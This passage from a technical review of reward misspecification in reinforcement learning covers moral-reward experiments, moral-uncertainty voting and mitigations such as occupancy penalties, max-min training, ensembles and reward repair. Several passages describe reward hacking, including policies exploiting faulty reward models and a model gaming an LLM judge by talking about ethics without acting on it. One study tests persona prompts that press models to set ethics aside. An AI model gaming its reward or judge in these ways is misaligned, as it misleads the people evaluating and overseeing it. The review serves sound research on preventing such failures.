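PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random actions in 13 cases, although it received the moral cost. In four cases its score matched plain PPO's to three decimal places, which could happen if the cost limit was so loose that the multiplier stayed at zero. Shaped PPO scored higher than PPO-Lagrangian in every case, by 0.19 to 0.91, but its result depends on how well the researchers chose the fixed multiple. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, an adjustable multiplier did better than fixed weights. Together, these results suggest that the settings matter at least as much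 as the choice between the methods.

The simulator reported every violation correctly, so these scores measure how well each algorithm handles accurate moral feedback. A learned detector of violations would add errors like those of the Jiminy Cricket classifier. The ranking itself can also be wrong. Rosen and colleagues note that a strict order can't represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

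### A rule from one moral theory

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) wrote moral rewards as short formulas and used them with PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The model's main opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move.

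| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The player's own points |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Combined | The player's own points, with the same deduction of 3 |

Deontological theories judge an act by whether it follows moral rules, and utilitarian theories by how much good it does for everyone. Every version also gave −6 for any answer other than the two permitted actions.

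These rewards have no learned part, so any error comes from the rule itself. For example, a penalty could be the wrong size. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the opponent does, so after the opponent has cooperated, the combined reward favours cooperation only if the penalty is larger than 1.

Over five runs, the selfish model learned to defect and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time and also avoided defecting against cooperators. After 500 episodes of selfish training, another 500 with a moral reward partly reversed the selfish strategy.

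The deontological model also learned to cooperate in general, although nothing in its reward encouraged this. After an opponent has defected, either move earns 0. The model happened to learn to cooperate in this situation, but a different starting model could have learned to retaliate and received the same reward.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the actions. The deontological model still avoided defecting against cooperators. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in a game where the highest combined payoff required defection.

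The payoffs may explain this result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint total is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 points whatever the opponent does, so always cooperating earns exactly the same reward as maximising the total. The reward stated the utilitarian goal correctly, but the game couldn't distinguish that goal from the simpler habit of always cooperating. The robot that fed a patient had the same problem when its training data couldn't distinguish $-d$ from $-|d|$. Tennant and colleagues also suggest that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account.

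In another test, the researchers kept the original action names but swapped their meanings. The models' behaviour changed, which suggests that training had attached moral meaning to particular words.

### A language model as judge

Most moral decisions have no table of payoffs, so a designer may have to get judgements from another model. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to reason about 680 dilemmas from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical viewpoints and to choose one of two actions for each viewpoint. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO rather than PPO, rewarding both the choice and the reasoning behind it.

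On unseen dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The score passes through a softmax that can magnify small differences between the theories, so these gains are not percentage points of accuracy. The targets are also based on Claude's interpretation of each theory, so if Claude misapplied deontology in some kind of case, the trained model would earn reward for copying the mistake. A model could also look fairly deontological by always picking the first of the two actions, which was the deontological choice 74.7 per cent of the time in the evaluation set.

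Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, combined the idea of rewarding moral reasoning with PPO and the prisoner's dilemma. The study, a preprint under review, trained Gemma 2 models with 27 and 9 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. It compared the untrained models with three kinds of reward:

- the game's points alone
- the points plus 0.5 times a moral score for the action, as in the work of Tennant and colleagues
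- the points plus 0.5 times a moral score for the reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning from 0 to 4, based on whether it followed deontological principles, how good it was, whether it supported the action, and whether it seemed designed to game the score. Nobody checked these scores against human moral judgements.

With a weight of 0.5, a model can earn more by defecting and defending its choice well than by cooperating. Under the payoffs above, defecting earns one point more than cooperating in a single round. If the judge's marks enter the reward on their full scale, cooperating earns the higher reward only when its reasoning scores more than 2 points above the reasoning for defecting. A model that cooperates with a perfect mark of 4 gets $3 + 2 = 5$, while a model that defects and earns a mark of 3 for its reasoning gets $4 + 1.5 = 5.5$.

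Singh tested the models on stories in which an agent chooses among four actions. Each action had a score from 0 to 1 based on ratings of harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, where lower is better. To test whether the effects of training persisted under a different framing, Singh added instructions that pressed the model to adopt a different persona or set ethics aside. On 30 stories, these instructions worsened the average score of the untrained 27-billion-parameter model by 0.162. The score worsened by 0.032 after training on moral actions and by 0.031 after training on moral reasoning. The 9-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, while the results for Llama were too uncertain to establish an effect.

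A larger experiment with the 27-billion-parameter model used 205 stories and five seeds. It added persona instructions to a quarter of the training episodes and included a control that received random rewards.

| Training | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure | Score when playing a named fictional character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
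| Moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

The moral rewards clearly helped, and exposure to the personas alone did not. But the best model still scored nearly four times as high as normal when it played named fictional characters that did not appear in training.

It is less clear that the morality of the reward caused the improvement. Random numbers have no consistent pattern for a model to learn, whereas the judge may have rewarded orderly, careful prose as well as moral reasoning. Singh acknowledges that the study lacks a control with a consistent but non-moral judge. The result for moral actions is also puzzling, because the 27-billion-parameter model cooperated more than 95 per cent of the time before training, and its action reward was positive in only 10 of 3,040 attempts. Singh suggests that rare but consistent signals may still steer PPO,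 but admits that another sparse reward might have had the same effect.

Training with either of the two moral rewards lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions from 78 per cent to 66.5 per cent. The answers were still readable, so the model had changed its judgements and not just its format. It chose better actions in the stories but agreed less often with people's moral labels. The 9-billion-parameter model showed no such loss without the added pressure.

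Singh also says that a model could exploit the judge by learning to hedge or name ethical theories without changing what it does, or by drifting towards the judge's own moral views. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores barely varied across training, which left PPO little to learn from. Singh concludes that this model learned to talk about ethics without acting on it.

### When moral theories disagree

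A utilitarian and a deontologist can agree on every fact about a trolley problem and still want different actions. There may therefore be no single true reward to compare a proxy with, so it may seem a mistake to say that a moral reward contains errors.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, first circulated in 2020, respond by training an agent to take several theories into account. Each theory $i$ gets a *credence* $C_i$, the degree of belief that it is correct, and its own reward $W_i$. The simplest method adds the weighted rewards together:

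$$R = \sum_i C_i W_i$$

If an agent weights each moral theory's reward by its credence in that theory, its choice depends on the arbitrary units of those rewards. Suppose a trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The utilitarian reward is −1 for diverting it and −5 for doing nothing, and the deontological reward is −1 for diverting it and 0 for doing nothing. With a credence of 0.1 in utilitarianism and 0.9 in deontology, diverting the trolley gains $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ and loses $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the agent does nothing. Multiplying the utilitarian rewards by 1,000 doesn't change what a utilitarian prefers, but it raises the gain to 400, so the agent diverts the trolley.

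Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use *Nash voting*, in which every theory has the same budget of votes and its credence determines how much those votes count. In a single dilemma, the best strategy for each theory is to put all its votes on the action it ranks highest. The agent then takes the action ranked highest by the theory with the higher credence, however many lives are at stake, and never chooses a compromise.

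*Variance voting* instead puts the theories' preferences on a common scale:

$$\text{vote}_i(a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected future reward of action $a$ under theory $i$, $\mu_i(s)$ is its average over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much the theory's values typically vary between actions. The agent multiplies each theory's vote by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. With this method, the agent's choice depends on the number of lives at stake and can be a compromise between theories.

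It has a different weakness. Suppose half the agent's dilemmas have 2 people in the trolley's path and half have 10. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action with a reward of −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist. The table shows the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley.

| People in the trolley's path | Without the doomsday action | With the doomsday action |
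|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Neither theory favours doomsday, yet with a credence of 0.6, making it available stops the agent from sacrificing one person to save ten. The large negative value increases $\sigma$ for utilitarianism much more than for deontology, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. A reward model that wrongly gave one action an extreme utilitarian score could have the same effect.

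No voting rule avoids every such problem. Arrow's theorem implies that if a deterministic rule ignores irrelevant options and never picks an action that every theory ranks below another, it must let one theory decide everything. Ecoffet and Lehman implemented variance voting with an algorithm related to Q-learning and used it in very small grid worlds. When the $\sigma_i$ are fixed, their method is equivalent to training on a single weighted reward, which PPO could also optimise.

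Moral uncertainty answers part of the objection but doesn't remove the disagreement, because somebody still has to choose the credences and the voting rule. Doomsday is wrong under both theories, so a reward model that scored it highly would be in error under either. Where the theories differ, a researcher can still measure errors relative to a stated theory, as long as they don't present the result as a measure of morality in general.

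### Scoring a policy with its own reward model

The other objection is that if the same model supplies the reward and grades the trained policy, a high grade may only mean that the policy has learned to produce outputs that the model scores highly.

Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, trained one classifier for each of five values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They then used PPO to train five copies of a 12-billion-parameter chat model, with a different classifier's score as the reward for each. They evaluated each copy by using the same classifier to score its answers to 5,000 new questions. The average score for care rose from 74.7 to 96.7 per cent, and for loyalty from 74.4 to 98.2 per cent.

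The new questions test whether the behaviour carries over to other prompts, but they don't test the classifier. Suppose a classifier trained to detect caring answers wrongly approves one in twenty uncaring ones. A policy that learned to write only the uncaring answers it approves would score 100 per cent on new questions too.

In Jiminy Cricket, the ban removed almost every command that the classifier flagged. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also used the classifier to score the agent, they would have found hardly any immoral acts, but the separate annotations showed an immorality of 1.90 per episode. Similarly, Singh discovered the fall in ETHICS accuracy only by using a test that didn't depend on the judge.

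Scoring a policy with the same classifier that rewarded it in training is cheap and shows whether PPO raised the reward, although the check is circular. If the score hasn't risen, there is little point in paying people to read the answers. A second classifier can provide a better check, but only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Two classifiers trained on the same labels may both miss a harm that the annotators overlooked.

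Dognin and colleagues used another measure, ROUGE, for their full system, which combines the answers of the five trained models to suit a user's moral profile. ROUGE measures the overlap in words between the system's answers and reference answers. It doesn't depend on the classifiers, but it is a weak test of morality because opposite judgements, such as "You should tell her the truth" and "You should not tell her the truth", can share almost all their words.

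## Methods that reduce the harm from reward errors

Developers can limit the harm from reward errors even when they can't remove every error. One method keeps the policy close to a base policy whose behaviour is known. Another gives less weight to scores that look unreliable, and a third corrects the reward as developers find errors in it.

### Correlation under the base policy

The first approach builds on the requirement, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that a proxy correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$, and let $J$ be the average reward over it, which is the discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. A proxy $\tilde R$ is *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if

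$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy.

The correlation depends on the base policy as much as on the reward model. The table uses the delivery robot's faulty reward model from earlier and keeps the ratio between giving way and passing slowly fixed.

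| How often the base policy squeezes past | Correlation between learned and true reward |
|---|---|
| 2% of encounters | −0.03 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.89 |

The learned reward isn't a correlated proxy at 2 per cent, which is why no KL penalty could help the robot in the earlier calculation. At 0.1 per cent it looks like a good proxy, even though it overrates squeezing past by the same amount.

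### A lower bound on true improvement

For any policy that avoids states and actions the base policy never visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the new policy's behaviour. The left side is the improvement people care about but can't measure, and the right side depends only on the proxy reward, the divergence and $r$.

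Take the robot whose base policy squeezes past once in a thousand encounters.

| New policy | Change in learned reward | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give way | +0.12 | 0.80 | at least +0.14 | +0.24 |
| Always squeeze past | +0.82 | 31.6 | at least −2.97 | −2.76 |

Squeezing past has the higher learned reward, but the bound correctly favours giving way. Dropping the constants from the bound gives an objective that PPO can maximise:

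$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The robot's best policy under this objective squeezes past in about 1 per cent of encounters and gives way in the rest. Its true reward rises from 0.76 to 0.97, but it squeezes past ten times as often as before. The bound covers the average true reward, which a policy can raise by replacing many mediocre actions with good ones even if it takes the worst action more often. If that action can kill someone, its frequency still needs a separate limit.

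### Why chi-squared, and why occupancy measures

Training for language models normally penalises the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the trained policy and those of a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a different divergence and apply it to something other than action probabilities.

The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy takes an action than the base policy does, so it adds only a small penalty for actions that the base policy very rarely takes. If the base policy takes an action once in a thousand times and the new policy always takes it, the KL divergence is 6.9 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 31.6. If the base policy takes it once in a million times, the KL divergence doubles to 13.8, while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises to 1,000. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the change with a KL divergence of only 0.006 has a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$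 of about 1.

Switching to occupancy measures addresses harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose that at each step the robot can turn into an alley it can't leave. The base policy turns in with probability 0.001 and the new one with probability 0.01. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.014 at each such choice, and an equally small change to a harmless choice would receive the same penalty. After 100 steps, though, the base policy has a 10 per cent chance of being in the alley and the new policy 63 per cent. The underdosing insulin policy fails in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a lower bound on the true improvement.

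For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They differ again when a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

PPO can calculate action probabilities directly, but nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a neural-network policy in a traffic simulator. *Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization* (ORPO), the algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, estimates the ratio of the two measures with a second network, the *discriminator*. It receives states and actions from both policies and learns which policy produced them by minimising

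$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big]$$

The best possible output is $d = \log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}})$. PPO then trains on an adjusted reward:

$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}$$

A state-action pair that has become a hundred times as common as under the base policy incurs a hundred times the penalty of a pair whose frequency hasn't changed. The algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

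If the discriminator learns too slowly, the penalty misses behaviour it should discourage. Liu and colleagues reran the original code and found that the discriminator's loss in the traffic task stayed near 1.4. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, so this discriminator was hardly better than guessing. With many more gradient steps per round, the loss fell below 0.2, and the policy spent much less time in situations that the base policy never visits. Longer training helped little on the insulin and epidemic tasks.

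### Results on five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on traffic, epidemic and insulin control, the tomato-watering grid world and a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds for each penalty at its best strength. Higher values are better throughout.

| Task | Base policy | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | Chi-squared, states and actions | Training on the true reward |
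|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −73,400 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not trained |

All of these penalties prevented the collapse seen with unpenalised PPO on these tasks. On the insulin task, the penalty on states and actions achieved 86 per cent of the gain from training on the true reward, but penalties on actions alone left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did.

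The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker than the evidence for using occupancy measures. On the language model, the difference between chi-squared and KL was 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results across seeds (0.27). On the insulin task, a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48,900, nearly as good as chi-squared.

On the epidemic task, even the best variant, a KL penalty on states alone, reached only −10.24, about a fifth of the possible gain. If the base policy is mediocre, a penalty for leaving it prevents large improvements. Medians also hide some bad runs. In traffic, the same penalty had a respectable median of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600, so at least one of the five runs must have done far worse than the median.

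These figures show what a well-tuned penalty can achieve. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, and Liu and colleagues point out that a real developer couldn't do this.

### Does a penalty do more than stop training early?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty only made PPO settle earlier on the same curve, which seems to contradict the idea that a penalty improves the outcome.

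The theorem is consistent with their finding. It applies to any policy, however it was trained, including one from an unpenalised run that was stopped early. It explains why a small divergence is safe, but it doesn't show that a penalty works better than a well-timed stop.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of one kind of penalty on one kind of task, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues also varied the kind of penalty and tuned the strength of each. On the insulin task, the occupancy penalty easily beat the base policy, but the action penalty didn't at any strength they tried. Stopping at different points on a single curve can't explain this difference, so an occupancy penalty apparently steers training towards different policies. It is less clear how much better those policies are than the best checkpoint of an unpenalised run, because the main comparison doesn't include one.

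For an ordinary chatbot, a KL penalty is a convenient way to stop optimization before reward errors do much harm, and replacing it with a chi-squared penalty may help a little.

### Planning for the worst compatible reward

ORPO trains on one proxy and limits how far the policy may move. Liu and colleagues (2026) instead consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. Any of these functions could be the true reward, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

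The inner problem, finding the worst reward for a given policy, has an exact solution. Let $\bar g$ be the policy's average proxy reward after rescaling, so that the proxy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The policy then maximises

$$r\,\bar g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}}) - \bar g^2}$$

This quantity is also a lower bound on the true improvement, in units of $\sigma_R$. For the robot that always gives way, it guarantees an improvement of at least 0.19, compared with 0.14 from the earlier bound.

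Dividing the objective by $r$ makes its penalty comparable with ORPO's. Both strengths below are in units of the proxy's standard deviation.

| Correlation $r$ | ORPO, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ | Max-min, $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 4.90 |

ORPO's penalty strength never exceeds 1, no matter how poor the proxy is, whereas the max-min strength grows without limit as the correlation between the proxy and the true reward approaches zero. This growth is sensible because the policy shouldn't change much based on a proxy that is almost uncorrelated with the true reward.

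However, the penalty strengths in the two methods multiply different quantities. The max-min version subtracts $\bar g^2$ from the divergence, so it does not penalize a policy for raising or lowering the frequency of each state-action pair in proportion to that pair's proxy score. In the robot example, the max-min policy squeezes past in 0.5 per cent of encounters, about half as often as under ORPO.

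On the same five tasks, max-min training had the best worst-case reward and a true reward competitive with ORPO's. The first result is partly expected, because the method maximises worst-case reward. Some of the advantage over the original ORPO came from better discriminator training, since ORPO improved when Liu and colleagues gave it the same training schedule. In a stronger test, they scored the trained traffic and epidemic policies on 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations. The max-min policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, though the results of all methods converged as the correlation fell.

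A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. A designer can read its worst-case weights to see which feature the policy is most likely to neglect. Its advantage shrank when the designer had left out a feature of the true reward, which is a common reward error.

### Guessing the correlation

Both methods need a decent base policy and a value for $r$, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return for each task, $r = 0.3$ for traffic and $r = 0.9$ for insulin. They say no principled method for choosing $r$ exists.

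The obvious way to estimate the correlation is to have people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour and compare their scores with the proxy's. This can fail badly when the reward model misjudges a rare action. If people accurately score 500 encounters with the robot that squeezes past once in a thousand, there is a 61 per cent chance that the sample contains no squeezing past. In that case, it has only two actions, which the reward model ranks correctly, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1. Both formulas then set the penalty to zero, and PPO can train the robot to squeeze past every time.

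A safer procedure would stage some rare, severe cases or assume a lower correlation than the sample suggests. If the assumed correlation is too low, the policy hardly improves.

### Ensembles and uncertain scores

Flagging uncertain reward estimates could also help. The usual method is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat how much their scores differ as a measure of uncertainty.

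Suppose five reward models score the robot's actions as follows, after adjusting their scores to a common zero point.

| Action | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Squeeze past | 1.5, 1.9, −0.6, 2.1, 0.3 | 1.04 | −0.6 | 0.01 |

The reward models in the ensemble score giving way similarly because their training data contain many examples of it, but their scores for squeezing past differ more. Squeezing past has the higher average score, but giving way ranks higher when we take the lowest score or subtract the standard deviation from the average. PPO can use either of these cautious scores as its reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that cautious ensemble scores reduced overoptimisation under PPO, and worked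 best when combined with a small KL penalty.

Banerjee and Gopalan apply the same idea to the size of the policy's changes. Their *variance-aware objective* restricts how far the policy may move on answers with uncertain scores, but lets it change freely where the reward models agree. They prove that this carries less risk than training on the raw reward.

Caution of this kind can also penalize excellent answers that are unfamiliar, because an ensemble may disagree about them as much as about dangerous ones. The method can't distinguish the two without more labels.

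### Shared data, shared errors

Agreement between reward models is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a part that all models share, with variance $c$, and an independent part with variance $v$. The error in the average of $k$ models then has variance

$$c + \frac{v}{k}$$

With $c = 0.09$ and $v = 0.16$, one model has a typical error of 0.50. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.35, but averaging even a thousand can't reduce it below 0.30. The spread between the models reflects only $v$, so it doesn't measure the error from $c$, which remains after averaging.

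Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. If annotators picked the longer answer whenever they were tired, every model trained on their choices will tend to reward length. The feeding robot's data was consistent with both a wrong reward and the correct one, and models with different random starting values may all learn the wrong one. If five models all scored squeezing past at about 1.5, the standard deviation of their scores would be tiny, and subtracting it would barely change the reward.

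*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models work better when their members differ in pretraining, not only in preference fine-tuning. Even those ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members could share an error. Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble of this kind on their language-model task. It improved the true reward only slightly over the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than max-min training. They suggest using an ensemble to build a better proxy reward and then applying their method to it.

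More diverse data should help more than extra reward models. Labels from different annotators, covering different prompts and kinds of harm, can reduce the errors that the models share, which training more models with new random seeds can't do.

### Discarding unreliable samples

Another option is to leave some scores out of training. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Model* (2024) observes that a reward model can be more reliable in some ranges of its scores than in others. On programming problems, very high and very low scores were more reliable than middling ones.

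PF-PPO has the policy write several answers to each prompt and ranks them by reward. It then keeps only some of them for the PPO update, such as the highest- and lowest-ranked. To choose a filtering rule, the researchers compare rewards with correctness on the answers that each rule would keep. This is easy for programming tasks because tests can check the answers.

Filtering removes noise but can amplify the reward model's overestimates. Suppose the delivery robot samples eight responses to an encounter and trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Its base policy squeezes past 2 per cent of the time, so at least one of the eight responses does so in 15 per cent of encounters. The faulty reward model scores that response highest, so the filter keeps it. Squeezing past then makes up about 7.5 per cent of the training data, nearly four times its share of the base policy's responses.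 A filter chosen on programming problems, where the top scores were reliable, would therefore be a poor choice for a reward model whose worst errors are overestimates.

### New labels for new behaviour

The methods described so far do not correct the reward model's mistakes. A developer can instead collect comparisons of the current policy's behaviour and retrain the reward model on them, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training.

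New labels are useful because optimisation makes rare errors more common. Among 1,000 clips of the robot's original behaviour, about 20 show it squeezing past. By round 15 of the earlier example, about 310 would, and annotators would almost certainly notice the problem. This works well in a simulator, but on a real pavement it would mean letting the robot endanger people to collect the clips.

Labels that compare only the current policy's trajectories may also be uninformative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a method that corrects a written proxy reward using such comparisons, choosing the pairs on which an ensemble's predictions differed most. In the tomato grid world, the policy went straight to the sprinkler, and the simulated judge preferred the trajectories that passed more tomatoes on the way. These preferences were correct, but because every comparison was between two bad trajectories,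 the method learned to value the tomatoes near the sprinkler and never explored the rest of the garden.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's behaviour, which avoids the need for new labels. This can't help with behaviour that is missing from the old comparisons.

### Repairing a written reward

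*Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, keeps the designer's reward and learns what to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network whose output starts at zero. A proxy reward that is wrong in a few situations needs only a small correction, which should take fewer comparisons to learn than a whole reward function.

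Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the current reward.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and from a *reference policy*, which may be a simple heuristic or an older controller.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in each pair, with one from each policy.
4. Refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy avoids the problem in the tomato garden. If the trained policy stands in the sprinkler while the reference policy waters three tomatoes, the difference in their behavior makes the error visible.

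The loss for $g$ has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of corrections along a trajectory. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalizes any correction to pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and penalizes raising the score of the better trajectory.

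Suppose the proxy gives 5 to a trajectory in which the delivery robot squeezes past and 3 to one in which it gives way, but a judge prefers the one in which it gives way. Raising the preferred trajectory's score to 7 or lowering the other's to 1 would reduce the first term from 2.13 to 0.13. The third term adds $16\lambda_2$ for raising the preferred trajectory's score and nothing for lowering the other's, so the method lowers the score for squeezing past.

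The direction of the correction matters because the reference policy may be mediocre. With the first term alone, the repaired reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did, so in the tomato task the trained policy copied the reference's route and ignored the other plants. Lowering the bad trajectory's score leaves untried options attractive. The second and third terms weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the data can eventually override the preference for lowering scores.

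### How many comparisons repair needs

The method compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, so 19 trajectories from each give 361 comparisons.

| Task | Trajectories from each policy | Comparisons per round | Comparisons after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and tomatoes | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Epidemic | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

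For insulin, the units are thirds of a full run, because whole runs took too much memory.

After two rounds, PBRR did much better than every alternative on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic, it matched learning a reward from scratch. Its results were steadier on most tasks. In the tomato task, learning a reward from scratch still failed after about 1,800 comparisons, two and a half times as many as PBRR used in two rounds.

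PBRR also beat PPO trained on the original proxy reward with an occupancy penalty, even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to tune that penalty. In some tasks, their reference policies imitated only a few demonstrations, and staying close to a weak policy limits how well the trained policy can perform. PBRR uses the reference policy for comparison but doesn't require the trained policy to stay close to it. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

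These results come from three seeds and use simulated judgements. People would need 208 hours to label the 12,482 epidemic comparisons at one minute each, and each comparison requires judging two 192-step lockdown histories. Many of the comparisons reuse the same trajectories, so they contain less information than an equal number of independent ones.

### Where repair stops

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, though not necessarily the best possible policy. The proof assumes noiseless judgements and comparisons of every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies.

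Suppose the reference robot passes pedestrians slowly, and the repaired robot stops for a minute whenever it sees one. A judge prefers the long stop and the proxy scores it higher, so the proxy is not corrected. If the proxy also scores the long stop above giving way, the robot will never try giving way, and no judge will compare the two and find that giving way is better.

Repair works best when the proxy's errors are overestimates, because PPO learns the overrated behaviour and the judges then see it, whereas an underrated action may never appear. PBRR still did best on the insulin task, where the proxy underrates good treatment because of its cost. Training for longer on the repaired reward gave equal or better results on the traffic and epidemic tasks, but performance on insulin eventually deteriorated, so a repaired reward can still contain errors that show up only with further optimisation.

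### What each method leaves unsolved

| Method | What it assumes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on actions | A decent base policy, and small changes in action with small consequences | Harm that builds up over many steps |
| Occupancy penalty (ORPO) | A decent base policy, a reasonable guess at $r$ and an accurate discriminator | Overrated actions that the base policy already takes, and rare harms that a better average can hide |
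| Max-min training | The same, with the true reward among those considered | Too little protection if $r$ is too high, and too little improvement if it is too low |
| Ensemble or variance penalty | Reward models that make different mistakes | Errors that all the models share |
| Policy filtering (PF-PPO) | Scores that are reliable in a known range | Bad answers with scores inside that range |
| New labels on current behaviour | A safe place to display bad behaviour, and judges who recognise it | Flaws that judges miss, and errors that appear after labelling stops |
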